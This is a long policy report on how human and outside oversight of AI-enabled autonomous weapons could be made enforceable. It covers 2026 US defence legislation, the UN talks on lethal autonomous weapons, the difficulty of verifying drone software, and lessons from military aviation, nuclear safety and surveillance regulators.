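Four representatives, three Democrats and a Republican, introduced a separate bill in July, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026). It would require the secretary to set up procedures to identify each person responsible for authorizing a use of force that involves AI. Intentionally lethal uses would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers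 push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because the "or" lets oversight suffice without approval, an officer who only watched a screen might meet the requirement for lethal uses.

The second rule is more demanding, but its usefulness depends on the quality of the other source. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, blames people who had failed to update a database for the strike on the Minab school. If he is right, an officer who looked up the building by hand in the same database would have repeated the mistake.

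### Whether the rules will become law

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a motion to open debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, and the Senate has not taken up the bill since, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats blocked the motion in protest at the war with Iran, which also held up rules on autonomous weapons that both parties in the committee had accepted. Kelly had already voted against the committee's draft despite his own amendment, objecting to its cost and to giving the administration "another blank check".

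Staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise. On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, began the Senate process for a package that might include the defence bill, government funding and farm legislation. He said the text might appear that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Negotiators had not released a final text by 4 December, so it was unclear whether any of the AI rules would survive. If the defence bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it expires and the new committees start again.

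### How strong each kind of provision is

The table lists kinds of provisions roughly from weakest to strongest. Its examples are all proposals except the yearly report and the stopgap funding law.

| Kind | Example | What happens if the department does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Yearly report on approvals and deployments | Nothing automatic; the committees can ask for it |
| Prohibition with waiver | Tokuda's amendment | The secretary can make the conduct lawful by sending a report |
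| Prohibition | No lethal force without appropriate human judgement | Congress has to establish a breach and then find a penalty |
| Certification | The test director's signature in Kelly's bill | Putting the weapon into service is unlawful, and a missing signature is easy to prove |
| Limit on funds | Travel money withheld until a briefing; no money for new programmes | The money stays locked until the condition is met or the law changes |

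Waivers can quickly make a rule ineffective. Congress passed a Russia sanctions bill in September 2026, and Trump had already issued a waiver favouring Russia by the time the defence magazine War on the Rocks reviewed the year's legislation that autumn. If a waiver requires a detailed report, a later inquiry can at least compare the signed explanation with what happened.

Suppose Congress enacts Kelly's certification requirement, and the test director has not signed the certification for the Army's tank-hunting drone because it attacked tractors in two trials. The Army is impatient and sends 200 of the drones to a unit overseas anyway, calling this an experiment rather than fielding.

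The director would know he had not signed the certificate but might not know about the shipment, while the unit that had the drones might not know the certificate was missing. A committee aide could connect the two facts by comparing the yearly deployment report with the list of certificates, if the report was complete and the aide had clearance to read it. Otherwise Congress would probably depend on an auditor, a whistleblower or a journalist to uncover the problem. The central incident record would help only if the unit reported its failures honestly.

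Once the committee knew, it could summon the Army secretary, who would say that an experiment does not count as fielding. The committee could subpoena the test results, and senators could delay the department's nominees. Congress could forbid further spending on the drone in the next defence bill, but this might take most of a year and would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

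Congress could avoid that fight by attaching the condition to the funding at the start. The law would bar the use of funds to buy or deploy the drone until the director certifies it. Finance officers would then have a legal reason to refuse payment before the drones left the factory. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available risk prosecution under the Antideficiency Act, although the Justice Department, which would bring the case, answers to the president too.

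Even this version would not be a third-party check, because the test director works for the department and the president can replace him. It would still improve on the present directive, since the department could not drop the requirement for his signature by changing its own policy.

A limit of this kind already affects autonomous weapons, though it was not designed for them. The stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December bars the department from starting new programmes or raising production above the previous year's rate. Work on a new autonomous weapon planned for fiscal 2027 generally cannot begin until Congress passes full-year funding. These limits apply regardless of how safe a weapon is, and they also cover ordinary equipment such as lorries.

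### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those the Army and Navy use to train their people and buy equipment. The Senate committee had proposed a similar command three months earlier. Its draft would allow the command but not require it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026).

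The officials setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command issued a timetable in an internal memo on 30 November. They plan to discuss the new powers with Congress by 31 December, send Trump a choice of commander by 7 January and begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new combatant command needs authorization in law. According to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation.

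The word "available" limits what Hegseth could do. He could assign staff, units and existing projects to the new headquarters and delegate his own powers to its chief. But he could not give the command a power that only Congress can grant, or a budget that Congress has not approved. The Senate would also have to confirm a permanent four-star commander, though an officer already in post could run the work in the meantime.

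AUTOWARCOM's place in the final bill is doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Leaving the command out could be a poor way for its opponents in Congress to restrain it. If Congress passes nothing and Hegseth delegates instead, the command will start without any conditions written for it. A statute could cap its contracts, require it to report, or keep testing outside the command. Members who want to stop it would have to forbid spending on it explicitly.

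A committee staffer said the Senate draft would give the new command some powers over testing and limited powers to buy equipment, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). PolicyRisk's summary goes further and describes the commander as the main operational test authority for autonomous systems. If that is right, the draft has a problem, because the officer responsible for getting drones to the troops quickly would also judge whether they were ready, while the same draft gives the independent test office more to do.

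### If the executive refuses to comply

War on the Rocks argues that Congress "cannot legally enforce its statutory requirements over a disobedient executive". It reports that the administration has responded to parts of the fiscal 2026 act by denying that Congress has the authority to limit its power, or by refusing to follow directions. On this view, even a well-drafted ban on autonomous weapons would work only if the administration chose to obey it, and Congress's remaining tools would be funding, investigations and impeachment.

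Courts do enforce statutes against the government. Judge Lin, for example, held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. But Anthropic could sue because the government had harmed it. A missing report on a drone harms nobody in a way that a court would readily recognise, so a breach of the rules on autonomous weapons might never reach a judge.

The same article responds that Congress's remaining powers are considerable and that it has mostly chosen not to use them. In 1986 Congress reorganised the joint command system over the Pentagon's objections, and it created Special Operations Command despite resistance from the services. A department that wants a new command, tens of thousands of drones and its own data centres has to keep asking Congress for money.

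Congress's power over money is strongest when the department needs more. Either chamber can refuse new funds by declining to pass a bill, and the president cannot veto a refusal. Taking back money already granted requires a new law, which he can veto. In 2025 Congress gave the department $152.4 billion outside the normal annual process, and by the end of September 2026 the department had committed $148.5 billion of it, leaving little for Congress to withhold.

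The administration again wanted to fund much of its autonomous programme in 2027 through a budget procedure that needs no votes from the minority party in the Senate. Its request included $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The House's budget plan allowed at most $60 billion for defence through this procedure, less than those two items combined, and the Senate had not adopted a plan.

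The department can rent a commercial model within an existing budget, but building government-owned infrastructure on the scale of $46 billion requires a visible request to Congress. Technical independence from developers could therefore make the department more dependent on legislators, as supporters of public capability would hope. Legislators would gain a check on autonomous weapons only if they attached conditions to the money before granting it.

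An inquiry is easier for Congress than a fight over funding, and it can reveal the facts legislators need to use their other powers. But the executive controls most of the evidence and can delay a subpoena in court. Impeachment can remove a defence secretary, but conviction needs two-thirds of the senators present, so impeachment is a remedy for extreme defiance rather than for lesser failures such as an incomplete test report.

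Democrats will take control of both chambers' committees on 3 January 2027. Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate rules, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Adam Smith, his likely counterpart in the House, says oversight of the department will be his party's first priority on the committee. He also wants to restore a subcommittee for investigations. Democrats and their allies had won at least 55 Senate seats by 12 November, enough to run the committees but short of the 67 votes needed in a full Senate to override a veto or convict an impeached official.

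## The United Nations talks and the problem of verifying software

An act of Congress would bind only American forces. Governments have been discussing international rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They have agreed on a working description of an autonomous weapon but not on whether new rules should be binding. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a rival is following such rules.

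### The expert group and its draft

In 2016 the convention's parties, now 128, set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). In 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

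Under the consensus rule, any single party can block a decision. The rule keeps the major military powers in the talks, but it also lets them remove any text they dislike. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's negotiating draft from December, would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. It says states "should" also limit the types of target a weapon can attack, how long and over what area it can operate, and how many attacks it can make by itself. Like the French ethics committee's guidelines, the draft gives no figures, and most of its provisions on human control, testing and legal review use "should" rather than "must".

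The draft defines an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* calls target selection the core of the definition, so the rules would not cover software such as Maven or Lavender as long as a person formally chooses each target.

On the group's last day, the chair recorded that delegations should read the September wording as referring to what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. He also distinguished a particular formation that soldiers have identified from a whole class of targets, much as Directive 3000.09 does.

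The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, thought a July version of the text was a good enough basis for treaty negotiations. But its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and restoring a limit from earlier drafts, which would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus, by contrast, may carry soldiers in the morning and be back in civilian use when the drone finds it.

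### The November conference

The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. The parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to such a treaty was "still open".

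About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article that relies on Reuters. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations.

The major powers had set out their positions in September:

- Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how its forces control their weapons.
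- The United States asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, and for voluntary exchanges about what states already do.
- China supported developing rules further and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, without saying what the rules should be.
- India wanted to continue deliberating, and warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research.

France said it could accept treaty negotiations but would settle for a mandate that everyone could support. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments.

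By contrast, in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York, 163 states backed a resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. A year earlier, 156 had supported a milder resolution that looked towards "future negotiation", as quoted by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). These resolutions are not binding, and a single state can still block agreement in Geneva.

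Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions negotiated treaties that way in 1997 and 2008. South Africa wants a treaty on autonomous weapons but warned against leaving the convention because rival forums could deepen divisions. A separate treaty could have stricter rules and even inspectors, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine and cluster-munition treaties and could stay out of this one too.

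### Why states review their own weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires parties to review new weapons. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not, although the Pentagon's own policy requires weapons reviews.

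Some lawyers think customary law obliges every state to conduct such reviews. Turkey said in September that it would conduct them only in accordance with its own obligations, and that joining the consensus did not mean it accepted the report's wording as settled customary law.

Article 36 leaves the review to the state that wants the weapon, and creates no body to check the review or receive its results. Governments would have resisted anything stronger, because a useful review has to describe what a weapon can do, how it fails and when a commander should not use it, which is information an enemy would want.

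The same secrecy explains why almost no state publishes its reviews, and Article 36 does not require publication. Manufacturers also want to protect trade secrets, and a government that published its lawyers' doubts could supply evidence for a later prosecution. The December draft encourages a "voluntary exchange of relevant practices", subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A state could follow that advice by explaining how its lawyers work without disclosing what they found.

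A conscientious internal review can stop an unlawful weapon early, and military lawyers can see test results that foreign inspectors would not be given. But other states have to trust the review's findings without seeing those results.

Software updates make verification harder. The December draft called for a new review whenever a change significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. In September, France and the United States both listed reviews of modified systems among the subjects that needed more work. The group thus left unresolved how to review modified systems, which is one of the most important questions about AI weapons because an army may retrain them every few weeks.

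### Whether anyone outside would check

Under the December draft, no outside body would inspect weapons, receive reports or judge whether a state had complied. States would conduct their own legal reviews and tests, and "effective internal mechanisms" would investigate incidents. The chair's summary of the September report mentions measures on responsibility and accountability but no inspectorate. In the transcript, France's delegate lists "verification measures" among the report's contents, but this may be an interpreting or transcription error, since the chair's summary mentions none.

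The ICRC's two additions would make some breaches easier to recognise, though neither would create an inspector. An investigator can more easily establish whether a drone attacked a person than whether its human control was "context-appropriate".

Turkey also put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Other governments may well feel the same. Without the code, a foreign inspector could watch how the drone behaved in a few trials but could not examine the instructions that produced that behaviour.

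The November conference could not review how parties were implementing the existing convention. InfoCom reports that, according to diplomats, Russian objections over procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled.

### Two identical drones

Suppose an army has two copies of the tank-hunting drone, with the same airframe, camera, radio, warhead and target-recognition model. When the first recognises a tank, it sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval, while the second attacks without waiting. The only difference between them is one line in a settings file, which turns the approval step on or off.

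A foreign inspector could weigh, photograph and X-ray both drones without finding any difference. If the army let her connect a laptop, she could read the setting, but only as it stood that day. After she left, a technician could switch off the approval step on a thousand drones with one update. Watching an attack wouldn't help either, because a burning tank looks the same whether a person or the software chose it as the target.

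A missing radio would be a clue that a drone selects its own targets, since it could not wait for an operator's approval. But a soldier might have picked the target before launch. The United States (2020) reminded the other parties that, under its definitions, the same tank-hunting missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how soldiers use it.

The September wording avoids part of this difficulty. It covers any system that can choose and attack targets by itself, so both drones probably count as autonomous weapons, whichever setting is on. The rules on human control would still depend on how soldiers use each drone, which the inspector cannot see. An army could also delete the attack function from the first drone before the inspection and reinstall it when war began.

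### What chemical weapons inspectors can examine

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is an example of a treaty verified by inspectors. States declare their stocks and relevant plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its inspectors visit the sites, compare the chemicals there with the records, and take samples. A state that wants a large arsenal needs tonnes of ingredients and suitable equipment, and nerve agents leave traces that a laboratory can identify long afterwards.

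Purpose also matters under this treaty, which allows chlorine for water treatment but bans it in shells. An inspector who finds a shell full of chlorine has found a violation. Finding target-recognition software in a drone is not enough to show one, because an army may lawfully own that software, so the inspector also has to find out how soldiers use it.

The treaty also lets any party demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another party, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, though it can shield unrelated secrets. The organisation's executive council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters vote. No party demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that demands one may have to reveal what its spies know, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

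Copying this power into a treaty on autonomous weapons would not be enough. Even if inspectors arrived within days, the army could already have set every drone to require approval. The visit might still discourage cheating if the army could not be sure of changing every drone in time.

### What technical checks could detect

Arms control has dealt with lookalike weapons before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. The missiles carried different warhead configurations, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons.

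Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside a neural network, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Even a perfect method would not distinguish the two drones, because they run the same model. It could help answer other questions, such as whether the model mistakes tractors for tanks.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States want AI scientists to take a leading role, alongside arms-control specialists, in developing better verification tools. Seismologists did similar work before the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty existed. From 1976, an international group of them worked out how a worldwide network could detect underground tests, and governments built on that work in the treaty. The seismologists had a physical signal to measure, but AI scientists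 would still have to find one for an approval setting.

Some existing techniques could answer narrower questions about the two drones.

| Check | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Sensors, weapons and a missing radio link | The approval setting |
| Digital fingerprint of the software | Any change to a file since the army declared it | Undeclared drones, and flaws in the declared file |
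| Trial on a test range | Whether a sample drone attacks without approval | Settings that the army loads later |
| Observation in combat under radio jamming | Attacks that continue after the link is lost | Whether a soldier chose the target beforehand |
| Tamper-resistant log | Whether somebody approved a recorded shot | Shots outside the log, and approval without thought |

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and in practice changing even one setting produces a different code. An inspector could compare codes without learning how the software works, which might partly satisfy Turkey's objection about source code. But she would need to know that the drone was reporting the code of the software it runs, and she would need access again after each update. The check would work best if the army had to declare every drone and every change, which few armies would accept.

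Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI. They point to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce suspicion, such as the American proposal for exchanges about national practice. These exchanges would not detect cheating, but they might stop one army from mistaking another's test for preparation to attack.

A treaty can be useful without inspectors. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has none, yet such lasers have not become a common weapon of war. A clear ban can discourage armies from buying a weapon and companies from making it, and it gives soldiers a reason to refuse an order to use it. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could have some of these effects. But doctors can recognise a laser injury, whereas investigators of a drone strike would usually need the attacker's records to find out whether anyone had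 approved it.

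## Outside inspectors in other secret or military fields

An army has good reason to hide how its weapons fail. A full test report on the tank-hunting drone would list the decoys that fool it, and an enemy who obtained the report would know which decoys to build. The main practical objection to a third-party check is that each outsider who sees such a report is another person who could leak it.

Governments already accept that risk in other fields. A British regulator oversees the safety of military aircraft, an American civilian board inspects nuclear-weapons plants, and British judges review secret applications to spy on people. These bodies differ in how independent they are of the people they oversee and in whether they can stop the activities they oversee.

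### The UK Military Aviation Authority

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe enough to fly. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team drew it up, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry, called the safety case "lamentable" (Haddon-Cave, 2009). In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the fire started when fuel leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

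The inquiry blamed the organisations responsible for the aircraft, not the crew. Three of them had worked on the safety case, one in a role described as "independent", but all three worked for the same project. Haddon-Cave wanted a single airworthiness regulator for the army, navy and air force, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority on 1 April 2010.

The authority's first charter made it "independent and autonomous" while keeping it inside the Ministry of Defence. The defence secretary appointed its head, who reported to a senior civil servant rather than to the commanders whose aircraft he regulated. According to Atherton (2014), it had a staff of 250, about 60% of them military, led by a senior air force officer. In 2015 the ministry placed it within a new Defence Safety Authority, which also runs inquiries into fatal accidents and stands outside the chain of command,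 according to the Ministry of Defence's *New Defence Safety Authority launched today*.

This separation is only partial. The head of the authority is not responsible for delivering aircraft on time, whereas Emil Michael both develops the Pentagon's technology and signs approvals for autonomous weapons. But an officer posted to the authority may later serve under a commander he once regulated, and the defence secretary is ultimately responsible for both safety and operations.

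The authority also has less power over permission to fly than its title suggests. A British military aircraft needs a release to service, a document that authorises crews to fly the type within set limits. Haddon-Cave wanted the new authority to take over responsibility for these releases. The defence secretary accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one (Toy, 2014). The authority writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft designs and enforces compliance, but the services kept control of the release.

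The Military Aviation Authority shows that a military regulator can handle complicated and changing technology. It has published material on certifying multi-core processors for safety-critical aircraft systems and has introduced rules on cyber-attacks. Its inspectors can require the air force to fix an aircraft's weaknesses without publishing them.

### The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

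The US Department of Energy runs the plants that make and maintain American nuclear weapons, and it also regulates safety at those plants. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because of growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public (Sosson 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). The Board has five seats for civilian experts in nuclear safety. The president nominates the members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

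By law, the energy secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, staff and information the Board considers necessary. The secretary may deny access to an individual who has no security clearance or no need for the information. The Board does not oversee nuclear weapon design, but it is entitled to the weapons information it needs for its own work, such as checking that a plant can take a warhead apart safely.

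The Board can make formal recommendations but cannot order a plant to change anything. The secretary must answer a recommendation within 45 days of publication, according to DNFSB's *About Board Recommendations*. The secretary may reject it, but under the U.S. Code (2023) must publish the final decision with reasons and send both to Congress. If the secretary accepts, a plan for carrying it out must follow within 90 days. If money or the needs of the weapons stockpile make the work impracticable, the secretary must also report that.

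When an agency must answer its inspector, the inspector can keep pressing a concern even after the agency rejects its recommendation. The Energy Department rejected a 2019 recommendation from the Board on the safety of its tritium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. The Board then required yearly reports on safety improvements there, including protection for nearby workers if an earthquake started a fire. It could not compel the improvements, and in April 2026 the Energy Department missed the deadline for that year's report.

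#### The 2018 order and its return

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, as Defense Daily reported at the time. The order also let the department decide what the Board needed to see. Congress responded in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2020 by narrowing the secretary's power to refuse access. It also barred the Board from publicly disclosing officials' protected internal deliberations, which implies that the Board may see them. The department revised its order, and in 2022 the two bodies signed an agreement on how access would work.

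Much of the old dispute came back in 2026. On 10 March two Energy Department officials, one of them Greg Sosson, told the managers of its sites to withhold draft safety standards and to send doubtful requests to headquarters. They pointed out that the Board is only advisory and the secretary remains responsible for the plants. They also wanted to protect the privacy of internal advice and to keep the Board away from facilities outside its remit.

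Some of the Energy Department's position is reasonable. Officials may write worse drafts if an inspector reads every one, and a nuclear site has ordinary buildings that are outside the Board's responsibility. But the law lets the Board decide what it needs, and Lee (2026), writing to the energy secretary as the Board's only member, noted that GAO had rejected the same position after the 2018 order. The Board has the better legal argument but no quick way to make the Energy Department accept it.

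In her July report to Congress, Lee (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called the Board's access problems the most significant in its history. In one case, the Board asked for the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety requirements at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. Officials replied that the reviews were for internal purposes only.

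Officials also paused a Board review of electrical testers at Pantex, although a stray current from a tester could be dangerous when the device being tested is a nuclear explosive. Board staff had asked for 33 documents, but the Energy Department stopped helping on 11 March while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction, and it had given no answer by July. In November, Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported that the Board still could not get some information about the Nevada nuclear site.

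#### A board with one member

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board needs three members for a quorum. Its chair left in January 2025, leaving two members, and the acting chair's term ended that October. Patricia Lee then became the only member, with a term that runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* reported that she was still the only member in July 2026.

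The fiscal 2020 act that strengthened the Board's right to information contributed to this. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the act also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired. That made it easier for a president to leave the Board without a quorum.

Before he left in October 2025, the acting chair, Thomas Summers, delegated some powers to the Board's staff, including the power to require reports from the Energy Department. Staff still inspect the plants. But The Spokesman-Review reported that month that the Board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January if nobody filled the empty seats. Those recommendations oblige the energy secretary to respond publicly. Lee says some Energy Department officials have also used the lack of a quorum as an excuse for not answering other requests, although the duty to cooperate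 does not depend on a quorum.

### British judges and surveillance warrants

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives British judges the power to block an action before it happens, which neither of the other bodies has. If MI5, the domestic security service, wants to intercept a suspect's calls, it applies to a minister for a warrant. The minister must decide whether the interception is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews that decision, and the warrant cannot normally take effect without the commissioner's approval. The military's head of intelligence can also apply for warrants through the same procedure.

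The prime minister appoints the judges, who are hard to remove before their terms end. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads them and also has inspectors who examine afterwards how agencies have used their powers. A panel of technical experts advises the Commissioner, so the judges do not have to work out alone what a new surveillance tool can do.

A judge who refuses a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can ask the Commissioner to reconsider, but cannot overrule the Commissioner.

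In an urgent case, the minister can issue a warrant at once. A judge must then approve or refuse it by the end of the third working day after it was issued. If the judge refuses, the warrant lapses and the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The judge may also order the agency to destroy what it collected. The Pentagon's waiver for "urgent military need" has no such deadline and requires no later decision by anyone outside the department.

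The Commissioner's annual reports show that refusals have been a very small fraction of decisions. Critics see this as evidence that approval becomes routine. While Parliament was debating the law, civil liberties groups such as Liberty objected that judges would review the minister's decision instead of making their own. The Commissioner responded to part of this objection in 2018 with guidance that judges would not approve a warrant merely because the minister's decision was not irrational.

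A low refusal rate could also mean that officials drop weak applications because they expect a judge to read them. The count of refusals leaves out applications that an agency improved or withdrew after a judge asked questions. It cannot show how carefully judges read the applications, just as a log of an officer's target approvals cannot show how carefully the officer checked the targets.

A case involving MI5 is better evidence of where the system is weak. In 2019, documents from a lawsuit by Liberty revealed that MI5 had for years failed to control how long it kept some surveillance data and who could see it. Judges had approved warrants after being assured that the data was safe. The Commissioner at the time, Adrian Fulford, concluded that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully, and a tribunal also ruled against MI5 in 2023. Even a judge who studied every application carefully would have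 approved warrants based on false information. This is why inspections matter, though in this case they missed the problem for years.

### How the three compare

| | Military Aviation Authority | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By the ministry it belongs to | By the president, with Senate approval | By the prime minister, from senior judges |
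| Access | From inside the ministry | Broad by law, but the Energy Department now refuses some requests | Warrant applications, plus inspections |
| Binding power | Can enforce safety rules; the services kept the release to service | None; the secretary must answer formal recommendations | Can block a warrant |
| Speed | Certifies designs before service; investigates after accidents | 45 days for an answer, 90 for a plan | Before use, or within three working days if urgent |
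| Publicity | Publishes its rules | Publishes recommendations; the secretary publishes final decisions | Individual warrants stay secret; annual reports give totals |

Only the Board and the Commissioner are third-party checks, since neither belongs to the organisation it oversees. Only the Commissioner's approval is enforceable in the way that matters for weapons, because the agency cannot waive it. The Board has the widest formal right of access, but it must rely on Congress when the Energy Department ignores that right.

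### How well the secrecy objection holds up

Nuclear warheads are among the most secret subjects, yet civilian inspectors with clearances have worked around them for more than three decades and can publish useful findings. In October 2025 the Board warned that safety at a Los Alamos plutonium plant depended partly on assumptions that "cannot be technically verified" (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). Residents and legislators could learn about the plant's problem from this warning, which nobody could use to build a bomb.

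The Energy Department's reasons for refusing access also weaken the objection. In the eight cases that Lee lists, officials wrote that material was internal, unfinished or outside the Board's remit, or that the Board would not be invited. None of the recorded reasons was that an inspector lacked clearance or that the information was too highly classified. Officials were defending their control over decisions, which an inspector threatens even without leaking anything.

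A few dozen cleared inspectors would add little to the risk of leaks, because contractors' engineers, test crews and the soldiers who operate a weapon already know a good deal about it. Secrecy is a better reason to withhold the inspectors' full reports than to keep inspectors out. The public would then have to trust inspectors whose evidence it cannot see, so it would matter more who appoints them and whether the armed forces can ignore them.

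### What carries over to weapons in combat

Inspection before a weapon enters service resembles what these bodies already do. Engineers take months or years to develop a drone, which leaves time for an inspector with security clearance to watch the trials and for officials to answer her objections in writing. Warrant approval is not a workable model for approving individual attacks, because a judge can take three working days over an urgent warrant and the tank-hunting drone may have only seconds before its target drives out of view.

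Mistakes with weapons are also harder to reverse than mistakes in surveillance. If a judge refuses approval after an urgent interception has begun, the agency can stop it and delete the recordings, but nobody can undo a strike that kills civilians. An exception that allows urgent action before approval is therefore more dangerous for weapons, although a commander under attack has a stronger case for needing one.

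Aircraft regulators have allies whom weapons inspectors would often lack. Pilots want safe aircraft, and the families of 14 dead servicemen could press their own government for an inquiry. The people most at risk from a mistaken strike usually live in another country and can't vote in the one that attacks them. An internal regulator would probably work hard to prevent a drone from attacking its own side's tanks, but it would have less reason to insist on protecting foreign bus passengers. Outside inspectors are most useful where internal regulators have little incentive to protect the people at risk.

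The evidence is also harder to reach. Investigators can often recover a crashed aircraft, and a plutonium plant stays in the same place between inspections, but a drone may destroy itself along with its target in territory the enemy controls. If the army has retrained the drone's software since the last inspection, the inspector may never have seen the version that made the mistake.

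## How an enforceable outside check on autonomous weapons could work

An inspection before an autonomous weapon enters service goes out of date when the army retrains the software, and it cannot show why a strike months later went wrong. The weapon therefore needs checks at several stages of its life. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have published ideas for each stage, but most either leave the decision with the armed forces or give outsiders no power to refuse approval.

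### Published proposals

One of the most detailed American plans is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act* (2026), a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June. It would write Directive 3000.09's two senior reviews into law without the waiver for urgent military need. It would also bar an uncrewed weapon that loses its radio link from attacking anything an operator had not already selected, so the tank-hunting drone would have to hold its fire whenever an enemy jammed it.

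Every reviewer under Schiff's bill works for the Department of Defense. The defence secretary would examine the weapons already in use and "immediately cease all use" of any he could not confirm were compliant. But the same paragraph lets him send Congress a justification for continuing to use them, which could undo the ban.

Other proposals bring in outsiders but give them less power. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes that a panel with at least one independent AI expert and one specialist in the laws of war conduct the weapons review. States would deposit the findings with the International Committee of the Red Cross within 90 days of the weapon becoming ready for use, so an army could use it before the findings were deposited. The proposal concerns software that attacks computers, but a similar panel could review a drone.

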